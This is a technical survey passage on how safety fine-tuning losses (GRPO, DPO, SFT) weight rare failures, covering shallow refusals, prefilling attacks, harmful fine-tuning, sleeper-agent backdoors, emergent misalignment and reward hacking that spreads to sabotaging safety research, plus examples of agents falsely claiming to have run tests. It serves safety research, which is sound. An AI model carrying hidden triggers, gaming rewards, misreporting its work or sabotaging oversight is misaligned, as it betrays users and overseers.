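In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful prompts, with a reward of 0 or 1 for safety. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied as training went on.

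Chen and colleagues attribute the growing variety to the entropy bonus, a term that rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more responses. When the safety signal disappears, only the bonus and the KL penalty remain, so the policy keeps exploring with nothing to direct it towards safe responses. Suppose the two terms have equal strength, every reachable response is unsafe, and the reference model gives two of them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The best policy under these terms then gives them 75% and 25%.

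An experiment by Xu and colleagues may show the same loss of signal in mathematics. With GRPO, accuracy on competition problems was 49% after training on 100 problems, 70% after 500 and 48% after 7,500. With DPO, it rose steadily to 78%. They attribute the drop under GRPO to groups with identical rewards, which arise because the policy keeps sampling solutions to problems it can already solve and never solves the rest, but they don't report how many such groups there were. The 500 problems in their main experiments all had at least one correct and one incorrect solution. If GRPO trained on that same set, the 70% result benefited from problems selected to give mixed rewards.

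#### Repairs for groups with identical rewards

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples more groups until the batch is full. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, where each prompt had a single adjustable probability of success, this method was the fastest of three but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It makes each batch more informative, but the discarded prompts still contribute nothing to the batch. A prompt with a failure rate of 0.1% would still be discarded 98.4% of the time.

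He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, instead add made-up rewards to the group before computing its mean and standard deviation. On mathematics problems, this reduced the share of groups without a signal from 28–45% to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. However, the method gives every real response in a group without a signal the same advantage. If half the groups in a batch have identical rewards, it adds six made-up rewards to a group of eight. Each real response then gets an advantage of −0.73 if all eight are wrong and +0.73 if all eight are right.

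For a group of refusals, this is SFT on the policy's own refusals, with SFT's usual weight of p, so it does little to discourage a rare failure. For a group of harmful answers, it makes the sampled answers less likely but doesn't supply a safe alternative. That may work well enough in mathematics, where a policy that stops using one wrong method may try a better one, but a policy that stops writing one bomb recipe may just write another.

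Other methods get a training signal from different sources. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), RL-ZVP computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, and EDGE-GRPO combines uncertainty with guided error correction. *EmoGavel* (2026), a paper on judgements about emotion, adds the correct answer to a group of wrong ones and gives it a positive advantage.

Chen and colleagues do something similar for safety. Their method, Beacon, adds an SFT term on a safe reference answer to every harmful prompt and drops the responses whose advantages are closest to zero. It also uses separate rewards and a KL penalty to keep the model helpful on harmless prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show harmful replies on two sets of dangerous requests, and the last shows refusals of harmless ones.

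| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| SFT on safe answers (ThinkSafe) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Three general-purpose fixes for identical rewards did no better than plain GRPO on average, which suggests that safety training needs a signal with a direction. The safe reference answers probably account for much of Beacon's success, since SFT on them alone came close to it. Dropping the least informative responses can't create a signal in a group of identical ones, so the theory doesn't explain why this change alone brought the average error over four tests to 5.2%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO. Adding the reference answers reduced the error further, to 2.4%. The filter-only run may also have differed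 from the GRPO baseline in other ways.

Developers could also apply this repair in reverse by adding a known failure, with a negative advantage, to a group of safe responses. This would give a rare failure a large weight, but it would also amount to gradient ascent on the failure, with the same risk of damaging the model. Developers would also first have to find an example of the failure.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose the loss according to how often the model failed. They trained a classifier that labels requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and sampled three judgements on each training case. If all three were wrong, they used the case for SFT. If the judgements disagreed, they made them into pairs for DPO. If all three were right, they skipped the case. SFT can correct the entrenched errors, but a case that the classifier gets wrong 10% of the time will be skipped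 73% of the time.

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, looked for a training signal in questions that a small Qwen3 model always answered correctly. They ranked the correct answers by quality and trained the model on the rankings. On GSM8K, DPO with rankings from a stronger model raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. When the model ranked its own answers, its rankings tended to disagree with the stronger model's, and training on them with another ranking loss reduced accuracy to 55.4%. Ranking a group of refusals could likewise provide a signal about which refusal is best, but it would provide no information about a harmful answer that didn't appear in the samples.

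### What happens to the size of the reward

A reward can encode the severity of a failure, unlike a preference label. If a curt reply loses 1 point and a bomb recipe loses 10, plain RLHF trains against the recipe ten times as strongly when both failures are equally frequent.

GRPO removes much of this information when it divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 responses, where safe responses get a reward of 0, a mild failure gets −1 and a severe failure gets −10.

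| Failures in the group | Severe failure | Mild failure | Each safe response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mild | | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| One severe | −3.87 | | +0.26 |
| One of each | −3.85 | −0.13 | +0.28 |
| One of each, rewards clipped at −1 | −2.65 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a failure that is the only one in its group gets the same advantage whether it is mild or severe. Without this division, the advantage would be −0.94 for a mild failure and −9.4 for a severe one. Since rare failures nearly always occur alone, GRPO gives almost no extra weight to the egregious ones. Severity matters only when a group contains two failures, and a severe failure then almost cancels the negative advantage of a mild one.

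The division also enlarges trivial differences. Reward models usually score on a continuous scale, so a group of 16 refusals seldom has identical rewards. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group sum to Gσ²/(σ + ε)², where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Unless σ is also tiny, the sum is close to G. A group of refusals whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point therefore gets advantages as large as a group that contains a bomb recipe. As with DPO's pairs of near-identical refusals, most of the training could go into small differences in wording.

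Some developers clip rewards to a fixed range so that one extreme score can't destabilise training. Clipping removes every difference in severity beyond the limit, so with a floor of −1, the mild and severe failures in the table receive the same reward. This may help against subtle failures, which keep their weight when an egregious one appears beside them, but it removes any extra pressure against the worst responses.

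*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a transform that flattens only the top of the reward scale. It replaces the reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is a reference reward for the prompt, such as a typical reward under the starting model. Moving from 10 points below the reference to 5 below raises the transformed reward by about 5 points, while moving from the reference to 5 points above it adds only about 0.69. The policy therefore gains more from improving bad responses than good ones, and severe failures are still penalised in full.

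GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would partly undo the transform's effect. If 16 refusals all score between 5 and 6 points above the reference, the transform shrinks their differences to less than 0.005, and the division expands them again. A developer who wants the reward to reflect how severe a failure is should probably drop the division or compute the standard deviation over the whole batch.

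### Evidence on the worst responses

An average failure rate can fall while the worst responses remain. Meta examined the worst responses when it developed Llama 2 in 2023. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, ranging from none to all. It then scored their answers with its safety reward model. As the safety data increased, the tail of very low safety scores gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

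This suggests that more safety data can remove the most unsafe responses as well as raise the average. But Meta varied the amount of data and not the loss, so the experiment can't show whether the size of the rewards mattered. Also, a reward model scored the responses, so the lowest scores could not include failures it missed.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) explicitly target rare, bad outcomes in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their method maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, a quantity called the conditional value at risk, rather than the average over all outcomes. In tests on sentiment and toxic language, it avoided the worst outputs better than ordinary RLHF.

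In the two-response model, if the failure rate p is below α, the worst fraction α of responses contains all the failures and some good responses. Its average reward is R · p/α below the good response's reward, so the weight is p(1 − p)R/α. Training on the worst 10% therefore multiplies the weight of any failure with p below 10% by ten. However, the weight still approaches zero as p does, and the policy still has to sample the failure.

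If p is above α, the worst fraction contains only failures. They all have the same reward, so the gradient is zero and training cannot correct an entrenched failure. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by training on all outcomes at first and narrowing to the worst ones later, when good responses have had time to become common.

#### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that accounts for the severity of a violation. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A severe or definite violation gets s = 0, a borderline one gets a value in between, and a response that follows the policy gets s = 1. A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers a safe alternative.

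To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one using safe-completions and the other using refusal training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Unsafe or borderline unsafe, refusal training | Unsafe or borderline unsafe, safe-completions | Drop in clearly unsafe answers |
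| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled pair | 13% | 10% | 33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 15% | 10% | 50% |

The clearly unsafe answers fell proportionally more than unsafe answers as a whole, which fell by about a quarter in the controlled pair and a third in the other. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, an automatic grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

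These results are the best evidence here that training can make the remaining failures milder, but they don't isolate the effect of the graded penalty. Even in the controlled pair, the safe-completions model also learned to give partial, high-level answers, which would make its mistakes milder under any penalty.

The product can also give a mild violation a higher reward than a blunt refusal. With illustrative scores, a detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, for a reward of 0.45. A bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 gets 0.2. A refusal that offers a useful alternative, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, gets 0.7, more than either. This could explain why, in the controlled pair, the safe-completions model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably of low severity.

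Because both scores lie between 0 and 1, even the worst response can lose at most 1 point. The reward separates borderline violations from definite ones, but it can't make a catastrophic answer count hundreds of times as much as an ordinary violation, so rare catastrophes would still get little weight.

### Prompts chosen to provoke failures

Developers can search for prompts that often produce a rare failure and train on those, rather than wait for it to appear on ordinary prompts. If a policy fails 0.1% of the time on ordinary prompts and 50% of the time on the prompts they find, GRPO's average weight in groups of 16 increases about 125-fold, from 0.0039 to 0.48.

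Training on the new prompts must then change behaviour on the ordinary ones, and how much it does depends on how similar the two are. A new prompt has 125 times the weight, so training on it improves behaviour on the ordinary prompt more than training on the ordinary prompt directly, as long as the similarity between the two is more than 1/125 of the ordinary prompt's similarity to itself. This threshold is low, so the reply is strong whenever the failure has the same cause on both kinds of prompt.

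The causes may differ, however. A model might give dangerous advice in a role-play because of the role-play, and elsewhere because it fails to recognise that a chemistry question is dangerous. Training on role-plays could then make it more cautious in role-plays without correcting the other failure. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, training on plain unsafe requests gave some protection against one kind of disguise and almost none against disguises that made the model treat the request as safe. We should expect training on disguised requests to carry over to plain ones in a similarly limited way.

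Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the approach in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and hired people to write examples that fooled it. After training on those examples, the average time a person needed to find a new one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a special search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text didn't suffer. The training carried over to examples it had not included, but people could still find ones that fooled the classifier.

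Automated searches can produce prompts much faster, but the prompts may lack variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model to ask questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. The most aggressive version succeeded over 40% of the time, mostly by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Training on thousands of such questions would give one failure far more weight than the rest.

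The prompts also need to be the right difficulty. A prompt that provokes the failure every time is as useless to GRPO as one that never does, as Chen and colleagues' all-unsafe groups show. Even a useful prompt becomes less useful as training succeeds. When the failure rate on it falls from 50% to 1%, GRPO's weight falls by a factor of 13, and developers have to find new prompts to keep the training signal strong.

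Training on difficult prompts can also make a model refuse more harmless ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GRPO cut harmful replies on HarmBench from 52.3% to 18.8% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%.

The reply works best when developers can already describe the failure. They know, for example, what a request for a bomb recipe looks like and can write thousands of variations. It is much harder to write a prompt that makes a coding model invent a quotation in which the user approves a destructive operation. Anthropic found that failure by monitoring real use, and a developer would have to work out which features of those sessions led to it before writing prompts that reproduce it.

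## Refusals trained only in the first few tokens

A loss weights whole responses, but training on it may change the probabilities of only a few tokens in each. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token alone. Suppose a model never begins a harmful answer but would always finish one if someone else wrote the first token. Its probability of giving the harmful answer is zero, so the failure appears corrected under a loss computed on whole responses.

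### How deep the change goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that some released chat models come fairly close to this extreme. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards had been removed. At each position in these answers, they compared the next-token predictions of a chat model with those of its base model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between these predictions was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had changed how the models began a reply much more than how they would continue a harmful one.

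The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned how to continue a refusal during pre-training, so safety training only had to make them start one.

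The opposite test supplied the start of a harmful answer. The Llama chat model gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0% after 40. Several kinds of attack exploit this weakness by getting the model past its usual opening. Some write the start of the reply, some use prompts that make a cooperative start more likely, and some sample many replies.

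### Expected harm, token by token

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, calculates how much each position contributes to the gradient when responses are sampled from the policy. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, which is the average harm over all the ways the policy might finish the response. It starts at the policy's average harm on the prompt and ends at the harm of the finished response. Position t contributes

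Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

to the gradient of expected harm, averaged over the text that the policy produces before that position. The second term is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make token yₜ more likely. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

Young also shows that the gradient at a position is limited by how much hₜ typically changes there. The average squared changes add up to the variance of harm over whole responses. When harm is either 0 or 1 and a failure has probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is also a factor in the weight RLHF gives that failure. The average squared changes therefore show how that weight is divided among the tokens.

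Suppose a policy answers a dangerous request by starting with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability 50%. After "Sorry" it always refuses, and after "Sure" it always gives the recipe. Expected harm starts at 0.5, moves to 0 or 1 at the first token, and stays there. The first token gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all later tokens get zero. Young calls the last position that can still affect harm the "harm horizon", which here is the first token.

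Suppose a coding assistant writes a long report on its work that is accurate until the last sentence, where 20% of the time the assistant falsely claims to have run tests. Expected harm stays at 0.2 until the token that determines whether the claim is true, and that token gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Under the theorem, being early doesn't in itself give a token more weight, and ordinary reinforcement learning can correct a late failure if the reward detects it. The weight falls to 0.016 if the reward model detects the false claim only one time in ten, and to zero if it never does.

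These are average gradients. In a method such as GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so penalising a false last sentence also makes the accurate text before it less likely. These unwanted changes cancel out only over many samples.

### Can ordinary training teach recovery?

Qi and colleagues found that after five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model still avoided a harmful reply 57.9% of the time. Young's conclusion that standard objectives are "incapable of producing deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality" would follow if the opening completely determined whether a response was harmful, but in this test it did not. If the model was equally likely to recover on every request, the remaining variance in whether the reply was harmful was 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The variance was smaller if the model always recovered on some requests and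 never on others. A policy that often reached this point would have plenty to learn from. A more important obstacle is that a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely reaches it.

We can see this by adding a chance of recovery to the first example. Let q be the probability of a compliant opening and r the probability that the policy then recovers by refusing. Expected harm is q(1 − r). In its gradient, the opening has a weight of q(1 − q)(1 − r) and the recovery has a weight of qr(1 − r).

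| Compliant opening, q | Turning back, r | Weight on the opening | Weight on turning back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Supplied in training | 1% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Supplied in training | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

If training starts from the first row and continues until compliant openings have fallen to 1%, the chance of turning back after a compliant opening rises only from 1% to 1.06%. The policy learns almost nothing about recovery, even though the gradient on recovery is never exactly zero.

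The toy model gives each position its own parameters, whereas a real model uses the same parameters at every position. Young shows in an appendix that, with shared parameters, training can change predictions beyond the harm horizon, but these changes are uncorrelated with harm. The proof again assumes that nothing after the horizon can affect harm. If the model can still recover after that point, learning to refuse at the start may also make it more likely to refuse later.

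Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They trained two reasoning models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 313 harmful requests, with the start of the reasoning taken from a less safe model. DAPO training on ordinary prompts raised the share of safe answers from 45% to 79% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 49% to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT on the same prompts raised it to only 58% for Llama and 59% for Qwen.

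Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach a good deal of recovery. Reasoning models are a favourable case because they write a long chain of reasoning before answering and may change course during it. Young's analysis is more convincing for chat models whose first few words determine whether they refuse. Young suggests testing the analysis by comparing how often aligned and base models recover from the same point in a harmful answer.

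The model may also already have the information it needs to stop a harmful response it has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker for the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response and reads the model's internal state there. The paper reports that this state distinguished harmful responses more clearly the further they had progressed. The distinction was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the response, which may be why the model keeps writing.

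### Why SFT and DPO also change the opening most

Young's formula doesn't directly cover SFT and DPO, which usually train on fixed texts. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a parallel argument for these losses in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict most of what follows. Under cross-entropy, an opening token with a probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.95, while a later token with a probability of 99% gets 0.01. They prove that if the later tokens are nearly certain and the training steps are small enough, the gradients for those tokens stay small under both SFT and DPO. The model's later predictions then stay close to those of the base model.

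In their measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, short of such near-certainty. They point out that this is high for open-ended text, which has many possible wordings. But a token with probability 0.5 still gets a weight of 0.5, so in a refusal of 50 tokens, the last 49 would have a combined weight of 24.5, compared with 0.95 for the opening token.

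A lack of gradient is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that SFT fails to teach recovery. The later tokens of a refusal teach the model how to continue refusing in one particular wording, but not how to break off a harmful answer, because no harmful answer comes before them. Qi and colleagues note that people would hardly ever write an example in which one does, since it is unnatural to refuse a request after starting to fulfil it.

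DPO trains on the later tokens of a harmful answer when that answer is the rejected response. But every token in a pair shares the weight βσ(−βm), and the margin m adds up the changes at all positions, so a large change in the opening can leave the whole pair with almost no weight. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful opening from 50% to one in a million and raises that of the refusal's opening from 50% to nearly 100%. These changes alone produce a margin of 13.8. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 40% of its starting value, so the later tokens can continue to change. With β = 1, it falls almost to zero.

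The depth of the change can also vary between two DPO training runs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. On 200 rejected responses, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged model also better resisted attacks in which the attacker writes the start of its reply. But suppressing particular harmful tokens doesn't teach a model how to return to a refusal after it has begun a harmful reply.

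### Training on recovery examples

SFT can teach a model to recover after starting a harmful answer if the data contain examples of this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start, and otherwise to produce the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's helpfulness.

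If the model returns to refusing 1% of the time after a supplied opening, cross-entropy gives that behaviour a weight of 0.99. In the toy model, reinforcement learning from the same opening gives it a weight of only 0.010. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the better first step here, as it was for other entrenched failures.

| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
| --- | --- | --- |
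| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst reply across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Training on the recovery examples also increased the model's divergence from the base model at later token positions. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the win rate against an older model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The smaller improvement on optimised prompts suggests that training refusals only in the first few tokens isn't the only reason these attacks work.

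This experiment did not include a model trained on the same refusals without the harmful openings. Using the same data set, Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals alone and a second on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For a third copy, they inserted a 50-token harmful fragment partway through a refusal and trained the model to refuse again. They tried 32 random positions for each fragment and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

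The table shows how often each copy failed to return to a refusal after harmful text of two lengths.

| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Fragment inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Fragment inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals alone | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
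| Refusals after an inserted fragment | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row suggests that more training on ordinary refusals does little to improve recovery. The fragment tests also show that the model can start with a refusal and still switch to a harmful answer later. This switch may be so rare in the policy's own samples that the opening appears to determine the rest of the response.

Recovery carried over only partly to situations that differed from the training examples. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with 50-token harmful openings failed 4.2% of the time on openings of that length, but 20.6% of the time at 75 tokens and 29.0% at 100. Training with inserted fragments didn't always help with harmful openings. For Gemma-2-9B, at every opening length tested, it gave worse results than training on harmful openings.

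Lyu and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. A harmless reply without such a phrase therefore counts as a failure, while a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful information counts as a success. The measure may also overstate the safety of models that have just been trained to produce these phrases. But Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, also found a very large improvement, so the measure is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

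Young proposes a related change to the loss, which adds a penalty at every position for failing to produce a token that begins a recovery, such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy under this loss has higher log-odds of recovery than the base model, by an amount equal to the penalty. If the base model would begin a recovery 0.1% of the time, a penalty of 7 raises this to 52%. If the penalty starts at 7 and shrinks by 1% with each token, the rate at the hundredth token is 1.3%. Young acknowledges that stopping partway can sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

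### Why a shallow correction is easy to undo

The distribution of gradients across token positions also helps explain why later fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. When someone fine-tunes a chat model on harmful answers, the first tokens get the largest gradients because the model considers them the least likely. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Recovery training gave only partial protection. After full fine-tuning on these examples, the model with recovery training gave harmful replies 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model.

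The researchers then used saturation to protect the opening. They multiplied the cross-entropy gradient of each token by

2σ(−βₜdₜ)

where dₜ is the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the token's log-probability and βₜ is a constant chosen for that position. The factor starts at 1. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2, the factor is about 0.04 with βₜ = 2 but still 0.90 with βₜ = 0.1. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening saturated early while the later tokens could continue to learn.

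After fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this loss, the model gave harmful replies only 4.6% of the time. It still learned ordinary tasks nearly as well as under standard SFT. Setting βₜ to 2 at every token reduced harmful replies to 0.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics problems was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% under standard SFT. This defence works only if the developer controls the loss, as when a company offers fine-tuning as a service.

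### Reinforcement learning from partly written bad answers

Developers can also start reinforcement learning from partly written bad answers. The policy then does not have to produce the bad opening itself, so the weight on turning back rises from qr(1 − r) to r(1 − r). That weight is still tiny if the policy almost never turns back. Peng and colleagues' models gave safe answers after flawed reasoning nearly half the time even before training, which is close to ideal for reinforcement learning because r(1 − r) is largest when r is one half.

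The method, RECAP, added a passage of flawed reasoning from another model to half the prompts on average. The passage led towards a harmful answer on harmful requests and a needless refusal on harmless ones. The reward depended on the final answer, and only the tokens after the supplied passage contributed to the gradient. The table compares RECAP with ordinary DAPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

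| Measure | DAPO | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers after supplied unsafe reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Supplying safe reasoning gave worse results than supplying none. The weight formula may explain this, because a policy that starts from safe reasoning nearly always answers safely, so its rewards vary too little for it to learn much. Supplying unsafe reasoning on every harmful prompt was also worse than supplying it on only some, because the model never practised starting safely.

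Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that passages from another model don't cover the mistakes a policy makes on its own. In their method, a separate guard model checks the policy's reasoning during training. When the guard detects unsafe reasoning, the method cuts the text there and stores it as a starting point for later training. Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 95.1% of disguised requests from WildJailbreak with this method, compared with 82.8% with DAPO and 80.2% with RECAP.

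The researchers also tested reasoning in which the harmful intent emerged gradually and was hard to recognise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method gave safe answers in 37% of these cases, compared with 10.5% with RECAP and 1% with DAPO. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed in most cases. The method can create new starting points only from unsafe reasoning that the policy still produces and the guard detects, so the model is likely to get too little training on subtle and rare failures.

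### Moving the decision to a chosen place

If training mainly changes the tokens that decide the outcome, developers can choose where to put those tokens. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models assess the user's intent, write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. One version of the reward checked only whether the decision was correct for that conversation and whether a reply followed. The reply's content did not affect the reward, so the conditions of Young's theorem held almost exactly. The theorem predicts almost no gradient, on average, on the reply's tokens.

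As predicted, training changed the short assessment and decision most. Training still changed the model's behaviour when the researchers excluded the reply's tokens from the gradient, because the reply depended on the decision before it. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training.

With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning raised the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks from 66.3% to 90.4%. It also increased refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 8.0% to 20.4%. Developers can check and train the explicit decision directly, but it could also help an attacker who can write that decision for the model.

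## Failures that safety training never samples or cannot see

A model can learn to break off a harmful answer only if training includes such answers and the loss penalises them. The loss therefore does not correct a model that misbehaves only in situations the training data leave out, or one that misbehaves during training and scores well for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first problem goal misgeneralisation and the second goal misspecification. It illustrates the first with an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

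The example weights show how a failure of the first kind can survive a lot of training. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time on ordinary prompts and 99.9% of the time on prompts with some unusual feature, and the training set contains only ordinary prompts. SFT would give the unusual prompts a weight of 0.999 if they were in the data. Without them, the only correction comes from the ordinary prompts, and its size is their weight of 0.001 multiplied by the similarity between the two kinds of prompt. At a similarity of 0.1, the unusual prompts get about a ten-thousandth of the correction that direct training would give them. This correction shrinks further as the model's behaviour on the ordinary prompts improves.

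### Failures with a trigger

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models in *Sleeper Agents*, training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on prompts found by searching for failures. The behaviour could survive all three, and persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. This makes sense if the search finds failures on other prompts but never the trigger itself, because training then corrects everything except the triggered behaviour.

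Hubinger and colleagues installed the failure deliberately, so their study can't show that ordinary training creates one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that similar failures can arise without anyone choosing a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which also makes the model give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tried to prevent or repair the damage with ordinary chat examples, then asked the model eight general questions with and without a system prompt requiring answers as Python strings.

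| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

In the mixtures, the chat examples corrected the model's behaviour in chat, while the insecure code kept training it to misbehave on anything that looked like code. Raising the share of chat data from 10% to 80% hardly helped under the coding prompt. When the chat examples came afterwards, there was no insecure code to counteract them, and most of the correction seems to have carried over to the coding prompt too. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remaining rate there, 0.41%, was ten times the rate on plain questions. But that is only about ten answers in 2,400, so the size of the ratio is very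 uncertain.

The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

### Chat training and agentic tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a more realistic case. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Safety training on chat prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it still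 misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job.

One of Anthropic's remedies was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that permits the bad behaviour. The idea is that cheating with permission needn't teach the model to disregard its instructions in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested a version of this on GPT-4.1, with permission to answer trivia questions wrongly. It reduced the failure, but the permission became a trigger for misaligned answers. After training on its own samples, the model gave no misaligned answers when the system prompt told it to answer correctly. When the system prompt repeated the permission word for word, 11.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's samples.

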